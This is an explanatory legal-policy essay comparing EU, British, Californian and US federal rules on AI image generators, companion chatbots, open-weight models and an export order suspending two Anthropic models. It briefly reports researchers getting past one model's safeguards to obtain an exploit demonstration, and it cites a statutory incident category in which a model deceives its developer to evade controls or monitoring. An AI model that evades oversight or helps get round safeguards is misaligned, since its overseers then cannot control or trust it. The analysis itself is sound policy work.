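In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, added two kinds of AI system to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. The first makes or alters realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The second makes or alters child sexual abuse material, as a 2011 EU directive defines it.

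In images of adults, "realistic" refers to the person rather than the setting, so a believable body in an absurd scene still counts, but cartoons and physically impossible bodies don't. The ban also doesn't cover pictures that reveal no intimate parts, or edits to an existing nude that don't make it more revealing, such as changing the background.

A company may not supply a system in the EU if the system's intended purpose is to produce this material. It also may not supply a general image tool that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification. Users break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of producing the material. Someone who designs posters with a poorly protected tool does not break the rule, nor does someone who gets a prohibited image by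 accident.

The regulation's recitals list safeguards that could take a general tool outside the ban. The safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Several of them depend on where the model runs:

| Safeguard | Hosted website | App with the model on the phone | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data | Works | Works | Works, unless someone trains the model further |
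| Training the model to refuse | Works | Works | Works until someone removes it |
| Filtering prompts and images | Works | Works while the app stays intact | The user can leave the filter out |
| Detecting abuse | Works | Only if the app reports back | Gone |
| Correcting a reported failure | Change the server | Send an update | Publish a new version, while old copies keep working |

The recitals allow for these differences to some extent. When people report a way around the safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures. What is reasonable depends partly on how the system is distributed, and the recitals give open-source releases as an example. They mention monitoring and reporting misuse only for providers that keep effective control of the system, such as by offering it through a website. The publisher of an open system therefore doesn't have to monitor what people do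 on their own computers, but it probably can't ignore a known way around the safeguards.

Henna Virkkunen defends banning the tools themselves in the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, arguing that removing images after the harm is "not nearly enough". The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines on how the ban works until 8 January 2027, so its reading of the harder cases isn't final.

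### The ban in five situations

If a website offers fake nudes of anyone whose photo a customer uploads, its owner breaks the ban whatever filters the site has, because producing those images is its purpose. Moving abroad doesn't exempt the owner. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers outside the EU that supply systems in the EU. The recitals allow for a service that makes such images with the consent of the person pictured, but the service needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent, and a box for the customer to tick would hardly be enough.

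*EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. The ban had been in effect for only one day, which is too short a time to judge it. But the maximum fine, €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, may also deter small operators less than it appears to. Large companies face the higher of the two amounts, while small and medium-sized companies face the lower, as *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains. A site with yearly sales of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000.

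A phone app that makes the same images on the device breaks the same rule, because the ban doesn't depend on where the model runs. Its developer has no uploaded photos or logs that could help identify victims, but investigators can install the app and see what it does. The Commission has asked Apple and Google what they do to keep such apps out of their stores, though copies already on phones may keep working.

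By contrast, the developer of a general photo editor with a built-in image model needs filters in the app and, because it doesn't see users' requests, a way for people to report misuse. It can then use an update to fix the faults these reports reveal. If the developer built the editor on another company's open-weight model, a national authority will usually supervise the editor. The AI Office supervises such systems only when the same company or group developed both the model and the product, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

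The ban is hardest to apply to a general image model that anyone can download. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 5, but Article 5 applies to AI systems, and model weights may not count as a system until someone adds an interface. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article on a Swedish internet-freedom site, Alexandersson (2026) argues that someone who modifies a model and offers a finished nudification system may fall under the ban. He finds it much less clear whether the ban covers distributing the weights alone. A publisher that supplies ready-to-run software with the weights has a weaker argument that the ban doesn't cover it.

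If the release counts as a system, much depends on what "significant technical modification" means. A model that produces a nude in response to a plain request needs no modification. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by the watchdog AI Forensics in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would produce a nude from a picture of a woman when plainly asked. If users first have to train the model further, the publisher has a better argument. But further training can be cheap, and once one person has published an altered version, everyone else can download it. It would make sense to hold the person who published the altered version responsible for it, and the original developer responsible for failures that ordinary users can produce with the original.

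Suppose a man adapts an open-weight model at home, makes fake nudes of a colleague and shows them to nobody. Alexandersson writes that the ban binds private individuals too. The Act's wording suggests otherwise, because it prohibits use only by a deployer, and someone acting for personal, non-professional reasons isn't one. A prosecutor could try to treat the man as a provider instead. Under the definitions in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a consolidated copy of the Act's first chapter, a person can put a system into service for their own use, and the personal exclusion applies only to deployers. But a provider must also act under their own name or trademark, a condition that fits poorly with using a model privately at home.

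The EU mostly relies on criminal law to deal with people who make these images on their own devices. A 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and then publishing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. It doesn't require them to punish people who keep the fakes private. Member states must already criminalise producing and possessing child abuse images, although a 2011 directive lets them exempt some wholly artificial images that the maker keeps for private use.

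### Britain's offence of possessing the tool

Section 72 of Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence in England and Wales to possess or supply an image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse material. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the holder ever produced an image. *Legislation* (2026), a briefing on a safeguarding blog, gives the maximum penalty as five years in prison.

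The act became law on 29 April 2026. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) said it would take effect on 29 June, but parts of a British act often start on different dates. In late July the official text of *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) was still labelled "Prospective", meaning the section was not yet in force. The offence applies only to conduct that takes place after the section comes into force.

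The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes defences for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. A minister can also permit other organisations to possess these generators for an appropriate purpose, such as testing what a model can do. Without permission, a developer that tests whether its model can produce abuse images risks committing a crime if the model does produce them. The government's technology department, DSIT, presented the reform as a way to stop such images at their source (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025). Legal testing is especially important for open-weight models because developers can't recall them after release.

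The EU's recitals also protect this kind of testing for child abuse material, where national law provides a defence. They contain no equivalent protection for nudification tests, but testers can use pictures of consenting adults or of people who don't exist.

Britain treats nudification tools less strictly than child abuse generators. Section 99 of the act, *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply such a tool, but does not mention possession. In October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the new offences. The man who adapted a model at home could be guilty in Britain for adapting it, even if he never shared the tool. Creating the fake image without the colleague's consent is a separate offence under a 2025 act.

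| Conduct | EU ban | British offence on child abuse generators | British offence on nudification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying a tool made for the purpose | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Supplying a general tool with weak safeguards | Covered | Probably not | Probably not |
| Adapting a tool at home for private use | Probably not | Covered | Covered |
| Possessing a tool that someone else adapted | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

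### From the operator to the holder of the file

When a website produces illegal images, the authorities can go after its operator and shut down its server. That cuts off every customer at once, and the server's records may identify them. None of this works once people have the model on their own computers. The possession offence addresses this by letting police seize those computers and prosecutors charge their owners, but they have to find holders one at a time.

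The offence also lets prosecutors prove a case without a log of prompts. They need only the file and evidence that someone made or adapted it for abuse. That evidence might come from the file's description, the material used to adapt it, or the place where the holder got it. A general image model doesn't meet this test merely because someone could misuse it.

Britain already had a similar offence for written material. A 2015 act made it a crime to possess a "paedophile manual", a document with advice on abusing children, and the 2026 act extends this to manuals about AI-generated images. The 2026 act also makes it an offence to carry out certain online activities, such as moderating a forum, with intent to facilitate child sexual abuse. This could apply to someone who runs a site where members exchange generators, even if that person has none on their own computer.

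### What the counts show about local models

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child abuse images online and has them removed. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, which makes the monthly rate about 2.8 times as high. Girls appeared in 98 per cent of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex. Figures DSIT published in November 2025 also show that images of children aged two or under rose from 5 in 2024 to 92 in 2025.

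These figures count individual images. The IWF also counts "reports", each of which refers to a web page that may contain one or more images, so the two sets of figures aren't interchangeable. Both depend on where the charity looks and how many people it has searching, but better searching alone is unlikely to explain a change of this size.

None of these figures shows how many images came from models on people's own devices. It isn't normally possible to tell from a picture whether a laptop or a server produced it, and the IWF can't count images that are never shared. In an earlier report, from October 2023, the IWF said users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. It warned that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, with no opportunity for detection. Local generation was therefore already practical in 2023, but the report doesn't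 establish what share of the images was made that way.

In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced 25 arrests in an international operation against AI-generated abuse material. The main suspect, a Danish man, had allegedly produced images himself and distributed them through a website that charged for access. Police had identified 273 suspects, searched 33 houses and seized 173 devices. Investigators could find users through the website, which they couldn't have done if the man had kept the images on his own computer.

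### Whether to punish the people who hold the tools

One objection to a possession offence is that police will rarely find generators except while searching computers for something else, often abuse images that are already illegal. Someone who keeps a generator on an encrypted disk and shares nothing gives them no reason to look. The offence may therefore only add a charge against people who would have been caught anyway.

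The extra charge for possessing a generator can still matter if the owner has deleted the images. The offence may also reduce the supply of generators, because a forum or hosting site has more reason to remove a file when possessing it is a crime. Most people who want such a tool would rather download one than adapt a model themselves. The Danish case also shows that at least some offenders share what they make. Like almost any rule, the offence probably has little effect on a careful person working alone.

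A second difficulty is that image models have many lawful uses. Artists and medical illustrators may need realistic bodies, and adults can make sexual images of fictional people or of real people who have all agreed. A law against possessing any model capable of producing abusive images would cover a large share of the image models on people's computers. Britain avoids this by covering only generators made or adapted for abuse, and the EU does so by considering the system's purpose and the strength of its provider's safeguards.

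Some cases remain uncertain under both laws. Developers might block lawful medical or artistic images for fear of a fine, even though the EU's recitals expressly protect many of them. In Britain, someone might download a model to make legal adult images without realising that its maker had also adapted it to depict children. Under English criminal law, people normally possess a thing only if they know they have it, but they don't always need to know what it is. Prosecutors should therefore have to show that the holder knew, or had good reason to suspect, what the generator was for.

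Civil-liberties critics can also object that the offence extends the state's reach into private computers. But the police can already search computers in cases of child abuse images, and a possession offence doesn't require anyone to scan a device in advance, so it's much less intrusive than having every phone report suspicious prompts. The danger is that politicians will see few prosecutions and demand automatic scanning to find more. Scanning for known generators would have the same weakness as Apple's abandoned photo plan, because whoever controlled the list could add other files to it. It would also miss a generator altered enough to look new.

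Punishing possession is also arguably unfair, because companies and publishers may profit from releasing models with poor safeguards while users go to prison. The EU's duty to build in safeguards partly addresses this, but Britain's general offence imposes no equivalent duty for a model that its developer didn't intend for abuse. Stronger duties on publishers still can't entirely replace liability for people who possess the models, since someone can adapt a well-protected model after downloading it.

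The case for punishing possession is strongest for generators made to produce child abuse images, because they have no lawful use outside authorised testing. A nudification tool can be used lawfully if the person in the picture consents. Britain's decision to punish people who make or supply nudification tools, but not those who merely possess them, therefore seems about right.

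## California's rules for operating systems, model developers and hosting sites

California has mostly put its duties on whoever supplies the operating system, trains the model, offers the chatbot or hosts the weights, whereas Britain's new offences can apply to someone who has a prohibited tool on a home computer. California's legislature has rewritten parts of two of these laws after open-source developers objected that the duties assumed control they didn't have. The laws go by their bill numbers, which start with AB for bills that began in the state Assembly and SB for those that began in the Senate.

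### Age signals from the operating system

The Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), passed in 2025, illustrates the problem, though it isn't about AI. From 1 January 2027, the provider of an operating system, such as Apple for iOS or Microsoft for Windows, must ask for the age or birth date of a device's main user when someone sets up an account. The system then sends app stores and apps the user's age group: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult. A parent setting up a phone for a 14-year-old enters a birth date once, and each app that requests age information receives only the age group. The act doesn't require anyone to check the date against an identity document.

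Apple and Microsoft can do this easily enough because they control their operating systems and setup screens. Linux, a free operating system, comes in many versions, some maintained by volunteers or small non-profits. Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that these versions may have no central user accounts, so their maintainers might have had to redesign the whole system to collect ages. The act also seemed to make programmers responsible even if they had only contributed code that ended up in an operating system or app. Open-source developers warned that smaller projects might have to stop serving users in California.

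The legislature responded with AB 1856, which passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 69–0 in late August 2026 (CyberInsider, 2026). The governor signed it on 10 September. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it is no longer an "operating system provider". The duty to ask for an age applies only if the system has an account setup feature. Software components that consumers can't get as stand-alone apps don't count as applications, which protects programmers who contribute code. A draft would also have made browsers and websites collect ages. EFF, a civil liberties group, campaigned against that requirement, and the enacted version omits it.

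The exemption depends on the licence, which is only a rough guide to how much control a distributor has. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, is published by a company and asks people to create an account during installation. The company could probably ask for an age too, but its open licences seem to exempt it. The exemption is also loosely worded, covering anyone who distributes "an operating system or application" on open terms. Microsoft publishes some open-source applications, so a very literal reading could exempt Windows, though a court would presumably reject that reading.

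Still, most families buy devices with an operating system from Apple, Google or Microsoft, so the act keeps most of its effect. If a teenager installs Linux, the device may send no age signal, but volunteer developers overseas were never well placed to prevent that.

### What SB 53 asks of a developer that publishes weights

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

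An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to guard against unsafe changes to a model after training and to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", as Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* explains. Nobody can shut down model weights that other people have already downloaded. Later drafts limited the shutdown to copies the developer controlled, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. SB 53, which Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes as a pared-back successor to SB 1047, relies mainly on disclosure.

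SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 per cent of that. A model with 40 billion parameters, roughly the largest a gaming card can run, would need about 417 trillion training tokens to exceed that threshold, more than eleven times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. The law therefore does not cover the models people run at home. It would apply to a developer that published the weights of a much larger model for others to run on servers.

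The act defines deploying a model as making it available to someone else to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Publishing weights lets people do all of these, so it counts as deployment, as does opening a hosted service. The definition excludes sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation.

A developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it deploys it, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer that, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its assessment of those risks for the new model. A developer of open weights can do all this as well as OpenAI can, because it holds the only copy of the model until release.

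After release, the main duty is to report critical safety incidents, and here open weights make a large difference:

| Critical safety incident | What the developer can detect once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals the weights without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury | Theft no longer makes much sense, and the developer doesn't see the changes people make to their copies |
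| A catastrophic risk causes harm, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model that does over $1 billion in damage | The damage would be obvious, but the developer needs outside evidence that its model was involved |
| Loss of control of the model causes death or injury | Only what victims, police or the press report, unless the developer was running that copy |
| The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Only what happens in copies the developer runs, since it has no controls or monitoring on the others |

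The last incident on the list is an unusually pure endpoint duty because its definition covers only deception of the developer. It would not cover a downloaded copy that deceived the person running it.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Both periods start when the developer discovers the incident or danger, much as the EU's deadlines start when a company becomes aware. A large developer that learns of an incident and does not report it can face a penalty of up to $1 million, which legislators cut from $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

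Members of the public can also report incidents to the same office, as the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) noted when the governor signed the bill. This is useful for open-weight models because a hospital's security team that recovers a model from an attacker's server can report it without first persuading the developer that its model was responsible.

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) argues that state AI laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A rule on keeping evidence would do little for downloaded models, because their developers have no logs to keep.

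### Who operates a companion chatbot on a laptop

SB 243, also in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis service. If an operator knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. SB 1119, signed in September 2026, adds independent child-safety audits and lets children sue if they suffer actual harm, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

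SB 243 defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. A company that sells a companion app with a built-in model fits this definition even if it never sees a conversation, and it can build the required reminders and referrals into the app. The app would need to send back a count of referrals for the yearly report, but the conversations can stay on the phone because the report can't contain personal information. Auditors can install the app and test it as a child might use it.

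The age act also helps here, because an app developer that receives an age signal counts as knowing the user's age group. From 2027, the maker of a companion app can therefore know a 14-year-old user's age group without reading what the user types.

Suppose instead that the 14-year-old installs LM Studio on a laptop, downloads Qwen3-8B and pastes in a description of an affectionate character from a forum. Alibaba supplied only the weights, which aren't a platform in any ordinary sense. LM Studio's maker supplied a general program that other people use to write code or summarise contracts. A lawyer could argue that the program is a companion chatbot platform because it lets people talk to one, but the model became a companion only when the teenager added the character. There is probably no operator in this case, since the person on the forum only wrote the description and the teenager can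 hardly owe herself a crisis referral.

The age signal may not reach LM Studio either. The age act applies to developers whose apps are in a store that carries other developers' software, but LM Studio's maker offers the program on its own website.

Legislators could close part of this gap by requiring the makers of general chat programs to build in a crisis number that appears when a user writes about suicide. This would sometimes annoy novelists writing about the subject, and a user could switch to an open-source program without the feature. But it would work better than most safeguards on a user's own computer, because someone in distress usually isn't trying to defeat it. The program also wouldn't have to report the conversation to anyone.

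### Sites that host image models

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) requires developers to put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems generate. The legislature passed it in 2024, but its duties began only on 2 August 2026. It originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. The mark must include the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time it made the content, and a unique identifier. The developer must also offer a free tool that lets people check whether its system made a particular file. The act doesn't require marks in text, so it doesn't cover the fraudulent bank email, though it would cover a fake recording of the bank's manager.

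AB 853 added a duty for websites, such as Hugging Face, that let Californians download a generative system's code or weights. From 1 January 2027, such a site may not "knowingly make available" a system that doesn't mark its output as the act requires. Because California's rule covers sites that offer the weights, it largely avoids the gap in the EU's marking duty that arises when a model and its interface come from different suppliers.

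It also lets California enforce its rules through the hosting site. Thousands of people in many countries may upload image models, some under false names, but the state can identify Hugging Face, fine it and get it to remove a file.

The rule originally mattered mostly for a few popular systems. Then the governor signed SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, which removed the million-user threshold with immediate effect. *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, an article on a software blog, points out that someone who posts an altered image model that people in California can download now has a developer's duties. The hosting rule therefore applies to unmarked image models from anyone in the world. SB 1000 does make compliance cheaper for small developers, because they can use another company's checking tool instead of building one.

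Under AB 853, a hosting site such as Hugging Face breaks the rule only if it knows that a model doesn't mark its output. Hyperdimensional's *Turning a Blind Eye*, an article critical of the law, overstates this duty by arguing that Hugging Face must now ensure that every uploaded model complies. The site would know if the uploader said so in the model's description or if someone sent it convincing test results, but it might not know about an obscure model that nobody had tested. The software blog expects cautious hosts to filter uploads, block visitors from California, or require uploaders to certify that their models comply. Requiring certification seems sensible, although uploaders who want to avoid the rule could certify falsely.

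Hosts have less reason to worry about fines than developers do. Each violation carries a $5,000 fine, and for developers every day counts as a new violation, so a developer that leaves one unmarked system online for 30 days could be fined $150,000. The act doesn't list hosting sites among those who face daily violations, and it doesn't specify whether a host commits one violation for each model, each download or each refusal to remove a file.

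Deciding what a host should check for is harder. The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but people who have the weights can often remove it. Developers have to mark content only "to the extent it is technically feasible". If durable marks aren't feasible for open weights, publishers may be fully exempt, and hosts would have nothing to remove. If publishers aren't exempt, publishing an open image model in California may be illegal. It would be more reasonable to require publishers to supply the model with marking switched on and accept that some users will turn it off. Most people don't alter their software, so platforms could still recognise the images they make.

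SB 1000 also deals with people who adapt a model. The July draft that Software Freedom Conservancy quotes required developers to reserve the right to revoke a licence, and to revoke it within 72 hours of learning that an identifiable user had removed the marking. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, objected, as did Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs. Open-source licences are meant to be irrevocable, so that people can build on software without fearing that its author will withdraw permission.

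Under the enacted version, published by CalMatters (2026), developers can instead notify the user within 72 hours. The user then has 96 hours to restore the marking or stop using the system, and to report back. If the user does neither or doesn't reply, the developer must tell the state's attorney general. Developers don't have to monitor what users do with their models. The publisher of an open-weight model must therefore act if it learns that a particular company has removed the marking, but it doesn't have to search for anonymous people who have done so at home.

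### Whether giving up control should reduce a company's duties

Slater concludes from California's experience that, as a general principle, duties should reflect an actor's "actual knowledge and control". He doesn't think open projects should be exempt from regulation, but he objects to making developers monitor and control everything people do with their work. AB 1856 and the final version of SB 1000 fit this principle fairly well, as does the law on companion chatbots when a company sells the whole app.

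If a developer's duties depend on how much control it keeps over its model, it can reduce them by giving up control. Suppose two developers train equally dangerous models. One runs its model on a server, keeps logs and finds out about an attack, so it has 15 days to report it. The other publishes the weights and never hears of the attack, so it has nothing to report. The second developer has arguably created the greater risk, because nobody can withdraw its model, but it has fewer duties.

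Atkinson (2025) argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that open-source generative AI should meet the same standards as proprietary systems, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research. This would remove any advantage open models get from lighter rules. But applying the same endpoint duties to open weights would amount to banning their commercial release. A ban might be justified for an exceptionally dangerous model, though it would be strange for Qwen3-8B, which hospitals and law firms could run to keep their documents private.

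Slater's principle can survive the objection if lawmakers assess control at the right time, which for a frontier model is just before publication. The company then has complete control of the model and knows it is about to lose that control permanently, whereas a volunteer who maintains Linux never had control over its users. The law can require a lot of the company at that point, including tests of a copy without safeguards, without requiring anything impossible later. SB 53 already treats publication as deployment, so California could attach such a duty there.

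Companies also gain less from giving up control than the objection suggests. A developer that publishes its weights lets competitors sell access to its model, which would normally cost it far more than keeping logs and writing incident reports. The maker of a companion app can't escape SB 243 by moving the model onto its customers' phones, because it would still be the operator.

Tying duties to knowledge also gives companies a reason to avoid finding things out. Under AB 1856, an app developer that receives an age signal counts as knowing the user's age group even if it "willfully disregards the signal", but the rule for hosting sites has no equivalent. A site must remove uploaded image models that it knows don't mark their output, so it may be able to leave them up by not testing them. California could fix this by treating a host as knowing whatever a simple automatic test of its most downloaded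 models would reveal. The host wouldn't need to know anything about the people using the models to run such a test.

A more serious weakness of SB 53 is that it doesn't set a level of risk at which a large developer must hold a model back. The developer only has to explain how it will take catastrophic risks into account when deciding whether to deploy. A company could state in its report that nobody will be able to detect misuse after release, and then publish the weights anyway. When release will make later duties impossible to perform, the developer should have to meet a stricter standard beforehand.

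## The June 2026 US export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

California's SB 53 lets a large developer release a risky model as long as it explains its reasoning. The federal government went further in June 2026, when it ordered a stop to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already released. It used export law, which exists mainly to control goods and know-how leaving the country. The order took effect within hours because Anthropic ran both models on servers it controlled. Export law largely does not cover weights that anyone can already download.

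### From the order to its withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

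The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) says the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern.

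Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An account shows who is paying but usually not their nationality, and many people use a model through their employer's software without having their own account. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses that they could be at risk if an internal tool passed a foreign employee's request to Fable.

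The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company later reported that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7.

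Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others with the Amazon report could check it. If the result was right, the government had shut down a hosted model over an ability that people could easily get elsewhere. Four members of Congress from both parties raised this possibility on 18 June in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), asking whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability and whether the department had tested all models against one standard.

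The government withdrew the order in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter from the Commerce Department allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

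In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but wrongly flags ordinary coding requests more often.

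Most of this bargain depends on Anthropic running the model itself. Anthropic can report malicious activity because it sees users' requests, and it had already begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. It can also apply a new filter to every user at once. A company that had published Fable's weights could still have offered early testing and a safer next version, but not the reporting or the filter.

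### Exports, deemed exports and releases

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute behind the order. Under it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. These cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use another item.

An export in the ordinary sense is sending or taking a covered item out of the United States. An engineer in San Francisco exports secret model weights by mailing a disk of them to Toronto or copying them to a server there.

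A deemed export can happen without anything leaving the US. If a company in San Francisco gives controlled technology to a Canadian employee there, the law treats this as an export to Canada, unless the employee is a permanent resident of the US. This is how an export order could apply to Anthropic's staff within the US.

A deemed export requires a "release", meaning that the technology or source code is actually revealed to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a brief look at an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access alone isn't one.

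BIS normally controls an item by putting it on a public list that sets out which countries and uses require a licence. It can act faster with an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually requires, and BIS can keep it confidential. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Because a letter binds only the company that receives it, the order left other developers free to offer models with similar abilities. OpenAI did limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month, but at the government's request.

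Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. One is a rule about items that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a power in the 2018 act to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The first is an awkward basis for a worldwide order, since it would hardly explain why civilians in other countries needed a licence. The members of Congress questioned the second, asking whether the department had followed the interagency process and public notice that the act requires. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

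### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to find a bug in a payroll program. Her question goes to a server, which sends back a few paragraphs of text. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might say it was controlling: the model's weights, the content of its answers, and access to the running model.

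Export law applies most clearly to the weights, because they are the technology itself. But a programmer who uses the model never receives them. An order limited to weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers but not its customers.

She does receive the answer, which could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop or use something on the control list, such as certain tools for cyberattacks. An article in Just Security describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, working with a specialist in the separate rules on arms exports, and concludes that public models can produce controlled technical information. But the order covered every answer the models might give, including harmless ones such as a repaired payroll program.

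The order stopped access to the models, but BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's server isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of American technology. Mayer Brown reasons that Congress would have little need for the bill if BIS already had that power.

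The government could reply that access eventually gives the model away, because a developer can send it huge numbers of questions and train another model on the answers, a method called distillation. The Harvard essay answers that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover the object code of ordinary software, the form a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the readable source code from it. This analogy seems right for the programmer in Toronto but is less convincing for a laboratory that sends ten million carefully chosen questions. Even so, an order aimed at that laboratory wouldn't need to cut off everyone else.

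Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority. A court could have settled the matter, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

None of the three theories covers on-device inference. When the programmer runs Qwen3-8B on her own laptop, nobody in the United States sends her the weights, answers her question or gives her access to anything, so there is no exporter even if the model writes out a controlled design. The only possible export happened earlier, when she downloaded the file.

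### Published weights

That earlier download is usually outside the rules as well. The regulations don't apply to technology or software that someone has already "published", which broadly means making it available to the public without restricting how people pass it on. Putting a file on an open website can be enough. This exclusion partly reflects the First Amendment, which protects free speech and, by extension, access to information. It is also practical, since a licence requirement achieves little for something a foreign government can easily download. Some published encryption software remains covered, however.

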